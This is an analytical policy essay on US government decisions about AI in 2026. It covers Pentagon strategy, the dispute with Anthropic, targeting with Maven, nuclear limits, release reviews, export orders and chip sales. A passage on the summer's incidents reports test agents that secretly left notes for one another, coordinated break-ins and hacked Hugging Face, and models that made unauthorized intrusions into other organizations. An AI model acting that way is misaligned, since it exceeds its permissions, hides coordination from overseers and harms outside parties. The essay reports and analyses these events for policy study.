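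A larger supply of chips would help show why Beijing emphasizes adoption. Chan reports that Huawei expects to make 750,000 of its latest AI chips this year. If Beijing gets enough advanced chips and still directs most of them to factories and public services, its officials probably believe what they have been saying. If it uses them for the largest possible training runs instead, the emphasis on adoption was mostly a way of coping with scarcity.

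The answer affects how long an agreement to go slowly would last. In the illustrative decision table, a government that sees AI as an ordinary tool gives up 2 points by deploying in stages instead of racing. A government that sees AI as a wish-granter, and has held back only because it lacks chips, would give up 40 points by deploying in stages once it had them.

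## Decisions about military use

China's chip shortage makes it hard to tell what its leaders believe about AI. The US armed forces have the access and money to buy some of the best models, so their choices should be easier to interpret.

If officials' conceptions of AI affect those choices, they probably do so in three steps. First, an official's conception shapes whether they think it would be worse to use a system that fails or to hold back one that would have worked. Second, that judgment sets a default for cases where nobody has good evidence either way. Third, the default determines who has to produce the evidence. American law on drugs and dietary supplements has the same structure. A drug maker must show that a drug is safe and effective before selling it, but a company can sell most dietary supplements unless the government shows they are unsafe.

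Let p be the chance that a new system fails badly in use, F the harm if it does, and D the loss from holding back a system that would have worked. The expected loss is pF from using the system and (1 − p)D from waiting, so an official should use it whenever p is below D / (D + F). An official who thinks delay is three times as bad as failure will use any system whose chance of failing is below 75 percent. One who thinks failure is three times as bad as delay will wait unless the chance is below 25 percent. These two officials will make opposite decisions about a system that both believe has a 50 percent chance of failing.

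Officials may also want to move quickly for other reasons, such as money or fear of a rival, and then describe AI in whatever way makes speed look sensible. To tell whether this has happened, it helps to know whether the description or the decision came first, and whether the same institution chooses a different default when a different mistake would be worse.

### The January 2026 strategy

The AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, makes speed the default almost everywhere. Pete Hegseth signed the six-page document on January 9. He wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he lists testing and certification, along with contracting and hiring, among the areas where policies slow the military down. A "Barrier Removal Board" meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.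 An office that refuses to share data with the department's AI chief has seven days to justify the refusal. Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a budget review.

Hegseth also requires officials to report how quickly they deploy AI, how long each cycle of operations takes, how much people use the systems and how the systems affect missions. Future funding depends mainly on use and mission effect. He does not ask for a count of errors or accidents, though a serious error might show up in the reports on mission effect.

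The strategy fits the tool conception best. Hegseth never mentions AGI or superintelligence, and he wants "rapid iteration where failure accelerates learning". That makes sense when failures do little harm and are easy to notice and reverse, as they usually are when a chatbot drafts a memo. One of his seven priority projects, which would give commercial models to three million military and civilian staff, is of that kind. Hegseth sets the same pace for another project, which would use AI agents to help manage battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", where a failure can kill the wrong people.

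In the rest of the strategy, he gives three reasons for his claim that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment": models are becoming "more robust every day", people learn from failures, and military AI is a race. He gives no numbers for any of them.

Hegseth does not define "alignment". Readers have mostly taken it to mean whether AI systems do what people intend, which is probably right. But elsewhere in the strategy, "aligned" and "aligns" refer to policies that agree with one another. If Hegseth meant that offices should act before they all agree, the sentence reflects his view of bureaucracy rather than of AI. The rules on speed would be the same under either reading.

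There is a good case for these rules. When Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked national security practitioners what holds back military AI, slow and outdated purchasing accounted for about a quarter of the answers, and one respondent expected the military with "the highest learning rate" to win even with slightly worse AI. But 62 percent of respondents also ranked AI that speeds up operations beyond commanders' control among their top three military concerns. Hegseth treats shorter cycles as a measure of success. In their foreword, Shanahan and Reiner recall from the Pentagon's early AI projects that algorithms failed where the data was worst, the testing weakest and the stakes highest. If that pattern holds, trials in easy conditions will not reveal the failures that matter most.

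### The June 2026 memorandum

On June 5 President Trump signed the White House memorandum *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), which covers the intelligence agencies as well as the military. He told agencies to remove unnecessary barriers and give their staff the most advanced models "without delay". He also asked for more caution than Hegseth had. Systems must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and commanders remain accountable for protecting Americans' privacy and civil liberties. The military and intelligence agencies had until early October to propose standard methods for testing AI and to speed up their purchases of new models. Trump did not say which takes priority if the tests take longer than the purchasing rules allow.

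The memorandum defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behavior so that it pursues "a given set of objectives". The idea of AI as an actor therefore has some place in the text, since an official who worried only about badly made tools would have little reason to mention internal behavior. But the most specific safeguard concerns people. It requires agencies to make sure, by contract or otherwise, that no company or adversary can disable a system the military depends on, or change it significantly without the government's knowledge. The memorandum has no comparable rule for a system that itself starts to resist correction.

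Between them, Hegseth and Trump put the burden of proof mostly on people who want to slow down or make an exception.

| Situation | Default | Who must justify doing otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| A company releases a new model | The military has it within 30 days | Anyone who needs longer |
| The AI chief asks for data | The office shares it | The office that refuses |
| Officers plan an exercise | They use AI in it | Officers who leave AI out |
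| A supplier repeatedly acts against the policy | The agency ends the contract | The head of the agency, who may grant a waiver of up to a year and must report it to the White House |

Trump also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, and told it to review the directive every year. The 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban autonomous weapons. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) warned that the update could radically change how the United States uses AI in war. Civil liberties advocates objected to the memorandum as a whole. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) argues that the memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. Officials could use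 the annual reviews to tighten the directive after an accident as easily as to loosen it.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

By the time Trump signed the memorandum, he and Hegseth had been in a dispute with the AI company Anthropic for more than three months. American intelligence and defense agencies had used its model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million over two years. That fall the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every limit on military use and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of its limits but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. This account comes mainly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin reviewed the emails and memos.

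*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) gives a different argument for each of the company's limits. Amodei thought that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defense but that today's models were "simply not reliable enough", and he offered to help the Pentagon improve them. That limit could therefore expire as models improve, unlike the limit on surveillance, which better models make more powerful. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and Amodei feared that AI could combine them into a complete picture of anyone's life. He considered "lawful" a weak safeguard because the law had not caught up with AI.

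Hegseth told Amodei on February 24 that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were understandable, but that no supplier would have a veto over the military. He gave the company three days to drop its limits on Claude's use. If it refused, he would either declare it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for foreign saboteurs, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Amodei pointed out that the first threat treated Claude as a danger and the second treated it as indispensable.

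The Pentagon and Anthropic seem to have disagreed more about who should decide when Claude worked well enough than about how well it worked. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, later said that Anthropic had told officials at a December meeting that they would have to call the company for permission to make an exception during an operation. Commanders would probably object to that whatever they thought of AI. Trump and Hegseth made the same objection publicly on February 27, when they announced that federal agencies would stop using Anthropic's products and that military contractors could no longer do business with the company.

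Michael then began to describe Claude more like an unreliable subordinate than a tool. In a memo of March 2 he called it a "black box controlled by a hostile party" that might hide biases or backdoors. In a television interview reported in Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Claims That Anthropic's 'Soul' Creates a Supply-Chain Risk*, he complained that the model had "a soul, a 'constitution'—not the US Constitution", referring to the principles that Anthropic trains Claude to follow. In a podcast covered by The Republic, he said he needed a partner for autonomous weapons "who's not going to wig out in the middle".

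In the January strategy, Hegseth considered imperfect alignment a smaller risk than delay, and by March a model that might not do what the military wanted was an "unacceptable national security threat". These positions are consistent if officials most fear not having a working system when they need it, because both delay and refusal leave them without one. Anthropic was worried about the opposite failure, a model that acts when it should not.

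The order of events makes it unlikely that the new description of Claude caused the decision. Until March 2 the Pentagon had not identified any supply chain risk from Anthropic. It had given the company a top secret clearance after 18 months of checks, when the limits on use were already in force. The morning after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract: "I think we are very close here." In April officials were discussing how the government could use Mythos, Anthropic's newest model. Lin concluded that the administration wanted to make a public example of a critic.

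Defenders of the Pentagon could cite two incidents it learned of during the talks. An Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation while talking to a software supplier, and an earlier version of Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The first incident ended when Amodei confirmed that the company had no objection, and the second involved the ordinary commercial model, which has more restrictions than the government's version. The incidents are evidence that a refusal can happen, but not that Anthropic would arrange one during a battle. The government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and did not contest evidence that the company cannot alter or shut down a model once the military has it.

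### The two rulings

Two courts reached different results on largely the same facts. Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. On September 25 a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026). The courts applied different statutes. The one in Lin's case concerns sabotage by "an adversary", while the other covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product. Training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation under the second law, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The majority wrote that what matters is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as reported by Huamani (2026) in *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. That reasoning could apply to any developer that trains its models to refuse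 requests, which includes all the leading ones.

The judges also had to decide who must prove what. Lin looked for evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its own model and found none. The appeals court asked only whether the Pentagon's fear was reasonable, and it resolved unclear points of law in the government's favor because national security was at stake, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). When the same court refused in April to suspend the ban, it weighed the possible harm to Anthropic, which it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", against having judges manage the supply of military AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

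The Pentagon has since told MeriTalk that it no longer uses Anthropic's products (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the government opposes. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to the rehearing, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

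### Maven and the war with Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, the day after Trump's order. The Pentagon had six months to phase out Claude and kept using it, while AI helped the military identify potential targets quickly, according to Fortune (2026). An official could reasonably think that removing Claude in the first week of a war was more dangerous than keeping it, even though using a model in combat while calling its maker a threat looks inconsistent.

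The main targeting system was Palantir's Maven. It combines intelligence from many sources and suggests targets to officers, and it reportedly ran Claude at the time. Newsweek reported in November that Maven had helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike during the war hit a school in the city of Minab and killed about 120 children.

The reason the military hit the school is still in dispute. Press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir said there was no evidence its software was at fault. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision on a strike, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in this one. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

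A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but about 42 people on duty around the clock could review each target for an hour. The US military could easily provide that many, though it is unknown whether it did. Outdated intelligence can also cause such a disaster without AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, partly because the people choosing targets relied on old maps.

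These explanations are hard to separate because AI can make an old mistake more likely to get past reviewers. A system that finds targets faster also goes through intelligence files faster, including files nobody has updated, and gives officers more suggestions to approve. To find out whether this happened, investigators would need to know what Maven displayed about the school, how old the information was, and how long the reviewers looked at it. Only the Pentagon and its contractors have those records. When deployment is the default, critics have to prove that a system did harm, often without access to the evidence.

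### The nuclear exception

The Pentagon does not apply its preference for speed to nuclear launch decisions. In December 2024 Congress made it US policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders. Shanahan and Reiner describe launch decisions as "walled off from AI as a matter of policy".

In the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, 96 percent of practitioners said that only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons, and 89 percent said that AI should not autonomously control nuclear command, control and communications, the network that detects attacks and carries orders. Limits on other uses had less support. Seventy percent would forbid AI to start military action that could escalate between countries, 67 percent would rule out autonomous cyber operations, 56 percent would forbid lethal force without human authorization,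 and 52 percent would forbid mass surveillance. Anthropic defended the last two limits, which have majority support but much less than the nuclear ones.

A mistaken nuclear launch could kill millions of people, and the survivors could not treat it as a lesson for the next attempt. An official who thinks a wrong launch is 999 times as bad as a delayed one, and who weighs the expected harms, would let a machine decide only if its chance of failing is below 0.1 percent. Nobody could show that by testing, because there has never been a real nuclear exchange to test against.

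Officials would make an exception for the nuclear launch decision whether they see AI as an ordinary tool, which can break, or as an actor, which might have other aims. Waiting for a human decision is also less risky for the United States because its missile submarines could retaliate even after a surprise attack. A country less sure of its ability to strike back has more reason to automate. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, known as Perimeter, that could pass on launch orders if an attack had killed Soviet leaders.

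The limit on AI in nuclear launch decisions is also narrower than it sounds. Shanahan and Reiner note that the military is adding AI to the sensors, warning systems and advice that precede a launch decision. A president might have only minutes to act on a warning that AI helped produce, and experiments on automation bias suggest that people often accept a machine's judgment under time pressure. The limit also appears to have lost one of its legal supports. Guidance issued under President Biden in October 2024 told agencies not to remove humans from steps critical to a president's nuclear decisions. Trump's June memorandum canceled Biden's memorandum and its "associated guidance", which appears to include that rule, and its public text does not mention nuclear weapons. A classified annex, due in September, may have restored the rule.

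### Other explanations

The military has a financial reason to use AI, whatever officials believe about it. Congress had already provided extra funds, and Hegseth tied later budgets to how much people use the systems, so an officer who doubts a system still has a reason to use it. Budgets do not explain the nuclear exception, since nuclear command is expensive to modernize and contractors would sell AI for it. They also do not explain why the Pentagon gave up a supplier it admired, although it had others.

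ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Survey* reports that 58 percent of 105 federal technology and security officials said their agencies had deployed AI agents or were trying them out, but only 28 percent were highly confident that they could do so securely. Booz Allen benefits from this result because it sells AI and security services to the government. Still, the survey suggests that agencies often go ahead before their own staff are confident, so a decision to deploy AI is weak evidence of what officials believe about it.

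Competition with China explains the speed better than any conception of AI does, because it gives officials a reason to hurry whichever conception they hold. Hegseth and Trump both justify speed by the need to stay ahead of adversaries, though neither document names China. Michael told the podcast that rivals such as China could give armed drones and underwater vehicles more autonomy. That possibility would give him a reason to move quickly even if he thought AI was only better software. To show that his conception of AI mattered, a researcher would need to find officials who fear China equally but conceive of AI differently and recommend different speeds. The Two Moonshots exercises came close to this, but nobody has published a comparable record of real Pentagon decisions.

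Military doctrine best explains the Pentagon's fight with Anthropic. Officers answer to civilian leaders, who answer to voters, so a company that can refuse certain uses of its product seems to have inserted itself into the chain of command. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that a supplier's power to withhold technology is an operational risk even if the supplier does not intend sabotage. The same doctrine supports keeping humans in charge of nuclear launches. It should make officials just as wary of weapons that choose their own targets, yet the Pentagon insisted on keeping that option open.

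Statutes limit how far the Pentagon can put speed first. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can waive only requirements that are not set by statute. Congress has written its nuclear policy into a statute, so the board cannot waive it, but the rule on human judgment over autonomous weapons is in a Pentagon directive, which the department can rewrite on its own.

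## Decisions about release and export

The Pentagon chooses the models it uses, but companies decide when to release a model to the public, and no federal statute requires them to get approval first. A president who wants to influence a release has to rely on executive orders, export rules and persuasion. President Trump has used all three, in a sequence that allows a before-and-after test.

For more than a year, Trump's administration removed restrictions on AI. Then, in April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company shared it only with the government and selected companies. Within two months Trump signed an order on examining such models before release. Officials may have decided only that AI was a more dangerous tool than they had thought, in which case they would worry mainly about who got hold of it. If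 they no longer saw AI as just a tool, they would also ask what a model might do that nobody wanted, including inside the company that built it.

### Removing the rules in 2025

In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their training and safety test results to the government. Trump revoked the order in his first week back in office. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025) said Biden's rules meant "onerous and unnecessary government control" and threatened American leadership. Trump's replacement order, reprinted in the Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order.

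These reasons are about government and would apply to any promising industry. Trump kept the same legal definition of AI as Biden, but disagreed with him about which mistake would be worse, and therefore about who should have to justify themselves.

In December 2025 Trump issued an order challenging the AI laws that several states had passed. In the order, published in the Federal Register (2025), he described "a race with adversaries for supremacy" that American companies could win only if they were free of "cumbersome regulation". He complained that 50 sets of rules would burden start-ups, and that Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination" might force models to give false answers. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from those with "onerous" laws. He also asked Congress for a single national standard that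 would still let states protect children and set rules for their own use of AI.

The December order does not mention cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control. Its language of supremacy fits the wish-granter conception, but an official who thought of AI as an ordinary, very profitable industry could have written the same text.

### The effect of Mythos

Soon after the Mythos announcement, Vice President JD Vance held a call with the heads of the largest AI companies. *How Anthropic’s Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* (Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews, 2026) reports he was alarmed that models able to find software flaws on their own could lead to attacks on small-town banks, hospitals and water plants, which local governments could not defend. Fourteen months earlier, in Paris, he had dismissed worries about AI safety. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on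 AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned bank executives about Mythos and complained in private that the White House cyber office was moving too slowly.

Officials asked Anthropic not to give Mythos to more companies and wanted more access for the government, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026), which covered Amodei's visit to the White House on April 17. Both requests are what one would expect from people who see a model as a weapon that they should have and others should not. Vance feared attackers. He had come to think AI was much more dangerous, but he still seems to have seen it as a tool.

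David Sacks, who had recently stepped down as Trump's AI adviser, shared this understanding but saw less danger. He said on his podcast that Mythos was not an existential threat as long as people used such models to strengthen their defenses.

Officials also disagreed about what to do. In May Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, compared the planned oversight to the Food and Drug Administration's review of drugs before sale. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, publicly rebuked him, saying that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers". Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that the Commerce Department, which already tested models from companies that volunteered them, competed with the intelligence agencies for control of the reviews.

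### Ninety days, then thirty

The resulting draft order would have let companies give national security agencies their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. The White House invited company leaders to a May 21 signing but canceled it about three hours beforehand. Trump told reporters that the order "gets in the way" of the American lead over China.

*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks had called Trump that morning. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also spoke to Trump in the final hours, and quotes a source who called the order "just something doomers wanted". Sacks feared that voluntary reviews would become licensing in practice, and that a later president might make them compulsory. This objection is about what the government might do later, so someone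 could hold it and still think Mythos was dangerous.

Twelve days later Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes its text as nearly identical to the leaked draft, but GigaLaw's *Trump Signs Executive Order Giving Government Preview of AI Models* notes that the government's preview is shorter, at 30 days. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses secret tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, and can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it. The developer and the government choose those partners together. A separate clause rules out reading any of this as a licensing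 requirement.

Whether a review lasts 90 or 30 days affects the government's workload as well as the companies' schedules. Frazier and Rozenshtein note that companies recently released six models in three months. At that rate, if every model were reviewed for the full period, officials would be examining about six models at any time under the 90-day draft and about two under the signed order. The shorter period therefore has a practical justification, though it also leaves less time to patch any flaws the models find. Frazier and Rozenshtein thought 90 days was worth the drawbacks.

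Trump justified the order by saying that advanced AI makes the country stronger but introduces "new national security considerations". The rest of the order's opening repeats his case against regulation, and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as the next step in the same policy. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, called it a belated attempt to "redo something it hastily dismantled", Eastern Mirror reported. He is partly right, but Biden's order had made reporting compulsory and covered more than hacking, including models that might escape human control through deception. Under Trump's order, a model that could help someone make a pathogen, or that deceived its testers, would be a covered model only if it was also capable at hacking.

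### The Commerce Department's letter

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed his voluntary framework, the Commerce Department used export law to order Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, in the United States or abroad, from two of its models. These were Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version with more safeguards that the company had just released to the public. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. To comply, the company shut off both models for all its customers, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

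Anthropic said the government believed it had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's head, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. The government again feared a tool in the wrong hands, but that danger alone does not explain why it restricted Anthropic's model. Security specialists quoted in *The White House Is Ratcheting Up Its War Against Anthropic* said OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do much the same work, yet the government did not restrict it. Kahn had noticed a similar difference in May, when officials blocked Anthropic from sharing Mythos more widely but paid less attention as OpenAI expanded access to GPT-5.5.

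Officials could answer that they had a specific warning about Fable 5. But the government had already helped test Fable 5's safeguards, and the Pentagon was fighting Anthropic in court at the time. That dispute probably helps explain the stop, which was temporary. By November the public could use a successor, Fable 5.2.

The letter also weakens the case for calling American policy voluntary. The June order only prevents officials from using the order itself as a basis for licensing. They kept whatever powers export law gave them, and companies knew this when they decided whether to offer their models.

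### The summer's incidents and the secret framework

Over the summer officials had to consider the danger of AI models causing harm without a human attacker. OpenAI's researchers reported that its agents, struggling with security tasks in a test, began in early May to leave notes for one another in an internal software repository. The agents later shared partial break-in methods, divided up the work, and eventually broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. At Meta, a contractor's mistake gave the Muse Spark 1.1 model internet access, and it broke into another company's systems. The UK's AI Security Institute counted 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations in its own tests, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off some safeguards. These accounts come from Nolan (2026), in *Washington is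 keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*.

On August 4 officials presented the leading companies with the framework that Trump had ordered in June. The companies agreed to it, but officials did not publish it. According to Nolan's sources, it covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose national security risks, without clearly defining either, and appears to leave out models with published weights. U.S. officials are very worried about open Chinese models, but Chinese companies would be unlikely to volunteer theirs anyway. The omission matters more for American developers of open models, who fear that customers will prefer products with the government's approval.

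One reported provision would limit the developer's own employees from using a model while the government reviews it. This comes closer than anything in the June order to showing that officials think differently about AI, because a model can do harm inside a company before release, as the OpenAI agents did. But officials might have wanted the provision only to prevent theft or leaks, and outsiders cannot tell which without seeing the text.

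### The accord of September 29

Six executives then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. They run or help run Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI. They promised four layers of checks: internal controls on each model, a team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board that receives the reports.

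The controls should monitor the "alignment" of models during training and use, and ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Here the model itself might do the hacking, so the actor conception had entered Trump's policy on release, at least on paper. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* points out that the wording follows disclosures by three of the signatories. Company heads also signed the text, so it may reflect their picture of AI more than the administration's. A reader who holds the tool conception could also take "unintended" to describe a faulty product.

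The accord gives the government a smaller role than the June order did. Officials and companies had seen models act against their makers' wishes, and the accord asks those makers to monitor their models more closely. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that companies "have to self-police". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance praised working with companies over regulating them. The accord has no penalties, though its signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

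On December 3 the administration and the companies set December 31 as the deadline for each company to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a process for its controls. Minimum standards for those controls should be in place by January 31, 2027, and each board committee "will aim" to have met by then, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

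Biden had obtained similar promises in July 2023, including internal and external security testing. After the 2024 election, a reporter asked 16 companies whether they would keep those promises, and only some said yes, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*. Companies had made more progress on testing than on public reporting, and it was unclear whether they had acted because of the pledge. Trump's dates make it easy to check whether each company has an auditor by New Year. It will be harder to learn what the auditors find, because under the accord they report to the company's own board.

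### Renaming AI

On the day of the accord, Trump also signed Executive Order 14434, which requires agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The rule covers letters, websites, reports and policy documents, but does not change existing regulations, contracts or grants. The order does not bind companies or the public, and it cannot amend a statute, so agencies now write "SI" in their own documents while applying laws about "AI".

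The order, printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, defines super intelligence as whatever the 2021 statute already counts as artificial intelligence. The legal meaning is therefore unchanged, and the federal term covers even a spam filter. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*, a law firm analysis, notes that federal terms may now differ from those in state laws, industry standards and other countries.

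Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a new legal definition that reflects the technology's abilities. The deadline was November 28, and no definition had been published by early December. The order only requires Kratsios to send the proposal to the president, so an unpublished one may exist. Congress would have to pass any new definition. On the day of the deadline, Trump wrote instead that the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make the term "super intelligence" mandatory. *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that neither the commission nor the White House immediately gave details, and that a binding rule would probably need a formal process and could face a free speech challenge.

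Trump said he ordered agencies to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" because "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake". "It's not artificial. It's very powerful," he said in remarks reported by MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. AI's poor public image was probably the stronger reason. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 71 percent of respondents wanted stricter limits on AI and 73 percent would oppose a new data center in their community. The order promises "limitless opportunities" but describes systems that "amplify human ingenuity", as a tool does. It does not claim that any system surpasses people in every field, so the new name is weak evidence that officials believe superintelligence has arrived.

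The ethicist Simon Coghlan objects that the name "super intelligence" blurs the difference between today's chatbots and systems far beyond human ability, including in debates about how to govern them. On September 29 the administration used the name both for frontier models that might hack other people's computers and for America.gov, a website where a chatbot answers questions about government services. An agency memo requiring "human control of SI" could now refer to either one, or to a future system that nobody could supervise.

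Officials may soon need the older meaning of "superintelligence". Eddy Keming Chen, a philosopher who studies AI, thought in February that superintelligence might be five years away and by September thought it could come within one, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI*. Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that he announced on October 4, has 120 days to report on risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Readers of the report, due around February 1, will have to work out from the context which kind of system each warning concerns. The new name also makes officials' beliefs harder to study, because a search of federal documents for "super intelligence" will now find mentions of ordinary AI software.

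### Chips and beliefs about AGI

Chip controls depend more openly on expectations about AGI. Strict controls make sense if AGI is near and decisive, training it takes huge numbers of advanced chips, and the United States and its allies can withhold those chips. In public, Biden's officials mostly justified their 2022 controls by the danger of Chinese military use. But Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke write in The Wire China that the officials reportedly also wanted to keep a lead over China in AGI. Biden's last major step, the "diffusion rule" of January 2025, also limited how many chips most other countries could buy.

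The Trump administration, whose officials Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke describe as more skeptical of AGI, withdrew that rule in May 2025. In July 2025, the White House said in *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025) that exports would spread American standards and reduce reliance on adversaries' systems.

| | AGI is near and decisive | AI is a technology to spread |
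|---|---|---|
| Winning means | Reaching AGI first | Having most of the world use American systems |
| Chips for China | Withhold them | Sell some, so that buyers stay with American suppliers |
| Chips for other countries | Limit them, in case they reach China | Sell as many as possible |
| Sign of failure | A Chinese model close to the best American one | Other governments running on Chinese chips and models |

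Officials could support strict controls without thinking AGI was likely. Suppose selling chips to China gains 2 points if AGI is far off and loses 100 points if the chips let China build a decisive system first. Selling is then better only if the chance of the second outcome is below about 2 percent. Supporters of sales can reply that a ban also pushes China to make better chips of its own, so withholding chips has a downside in both cases.

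In December 2025, the month Trump described a race for supremacy, his administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese buyers. By May 11, 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, including 150,000 for the Chinese company Tencent, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Huawei expects to make 750,000 of its latest AI chips this year. If each approved chip did as much work as an H100, together they could reach the European Union's computing threshold for the riskiest models in about eight hours. None had shipped by May, and Nvidia later said it had halted the shipments.

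In June the Commerce Department barred every foreign national from two American models, but its licensing policy allowed Chinese companies to buy chips that could help them train similar models. Officials could hold both positions if they saw Mythos as a present danger and a Chinese equivalent as a distant one. Someone who expected AGI to arrive soon and be decisive would find the chip sales much harder to accept.

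The policy tightened in November, after a scandal over whether Chinese intelligence had targeted Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia. Huang resigned, and the board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump lobbied its members. On November 16 the Commerce Department moved to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centers. A week later it put export restrictions on seven Southeast Asian companies, including an Nvidia customer suspected of smuggling. Leaders of both parties in the House want the annual defense bill to include chip limits, and one proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. Concerns about espionage and smuggling prompted the tightening, and no official seems to have cited a new estimate of when AGI will arrive.

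### Elections, lobbying and incidents

The midterm elections explain the form of the September measures well. Trump signed the accord and the renaming order five weeks before the vote, when polls showed broad distrust of AI. His supporters were divided. In May, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other allies had asked him to require tests of powerful models. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, 79 percent of Republican voters favored government testing before release. A president who disliked regulation but wanted to reassure voters would have reason to choose a ceremony, a pledge and a more appealing name. If Trump was trying to reassure voters, he did not succeed. Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice.

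Elections explain the spring's decisions less well. Voters complained mostly about jobs, children and data centers, while Vance's alarm on a private call was about cyberattacks.

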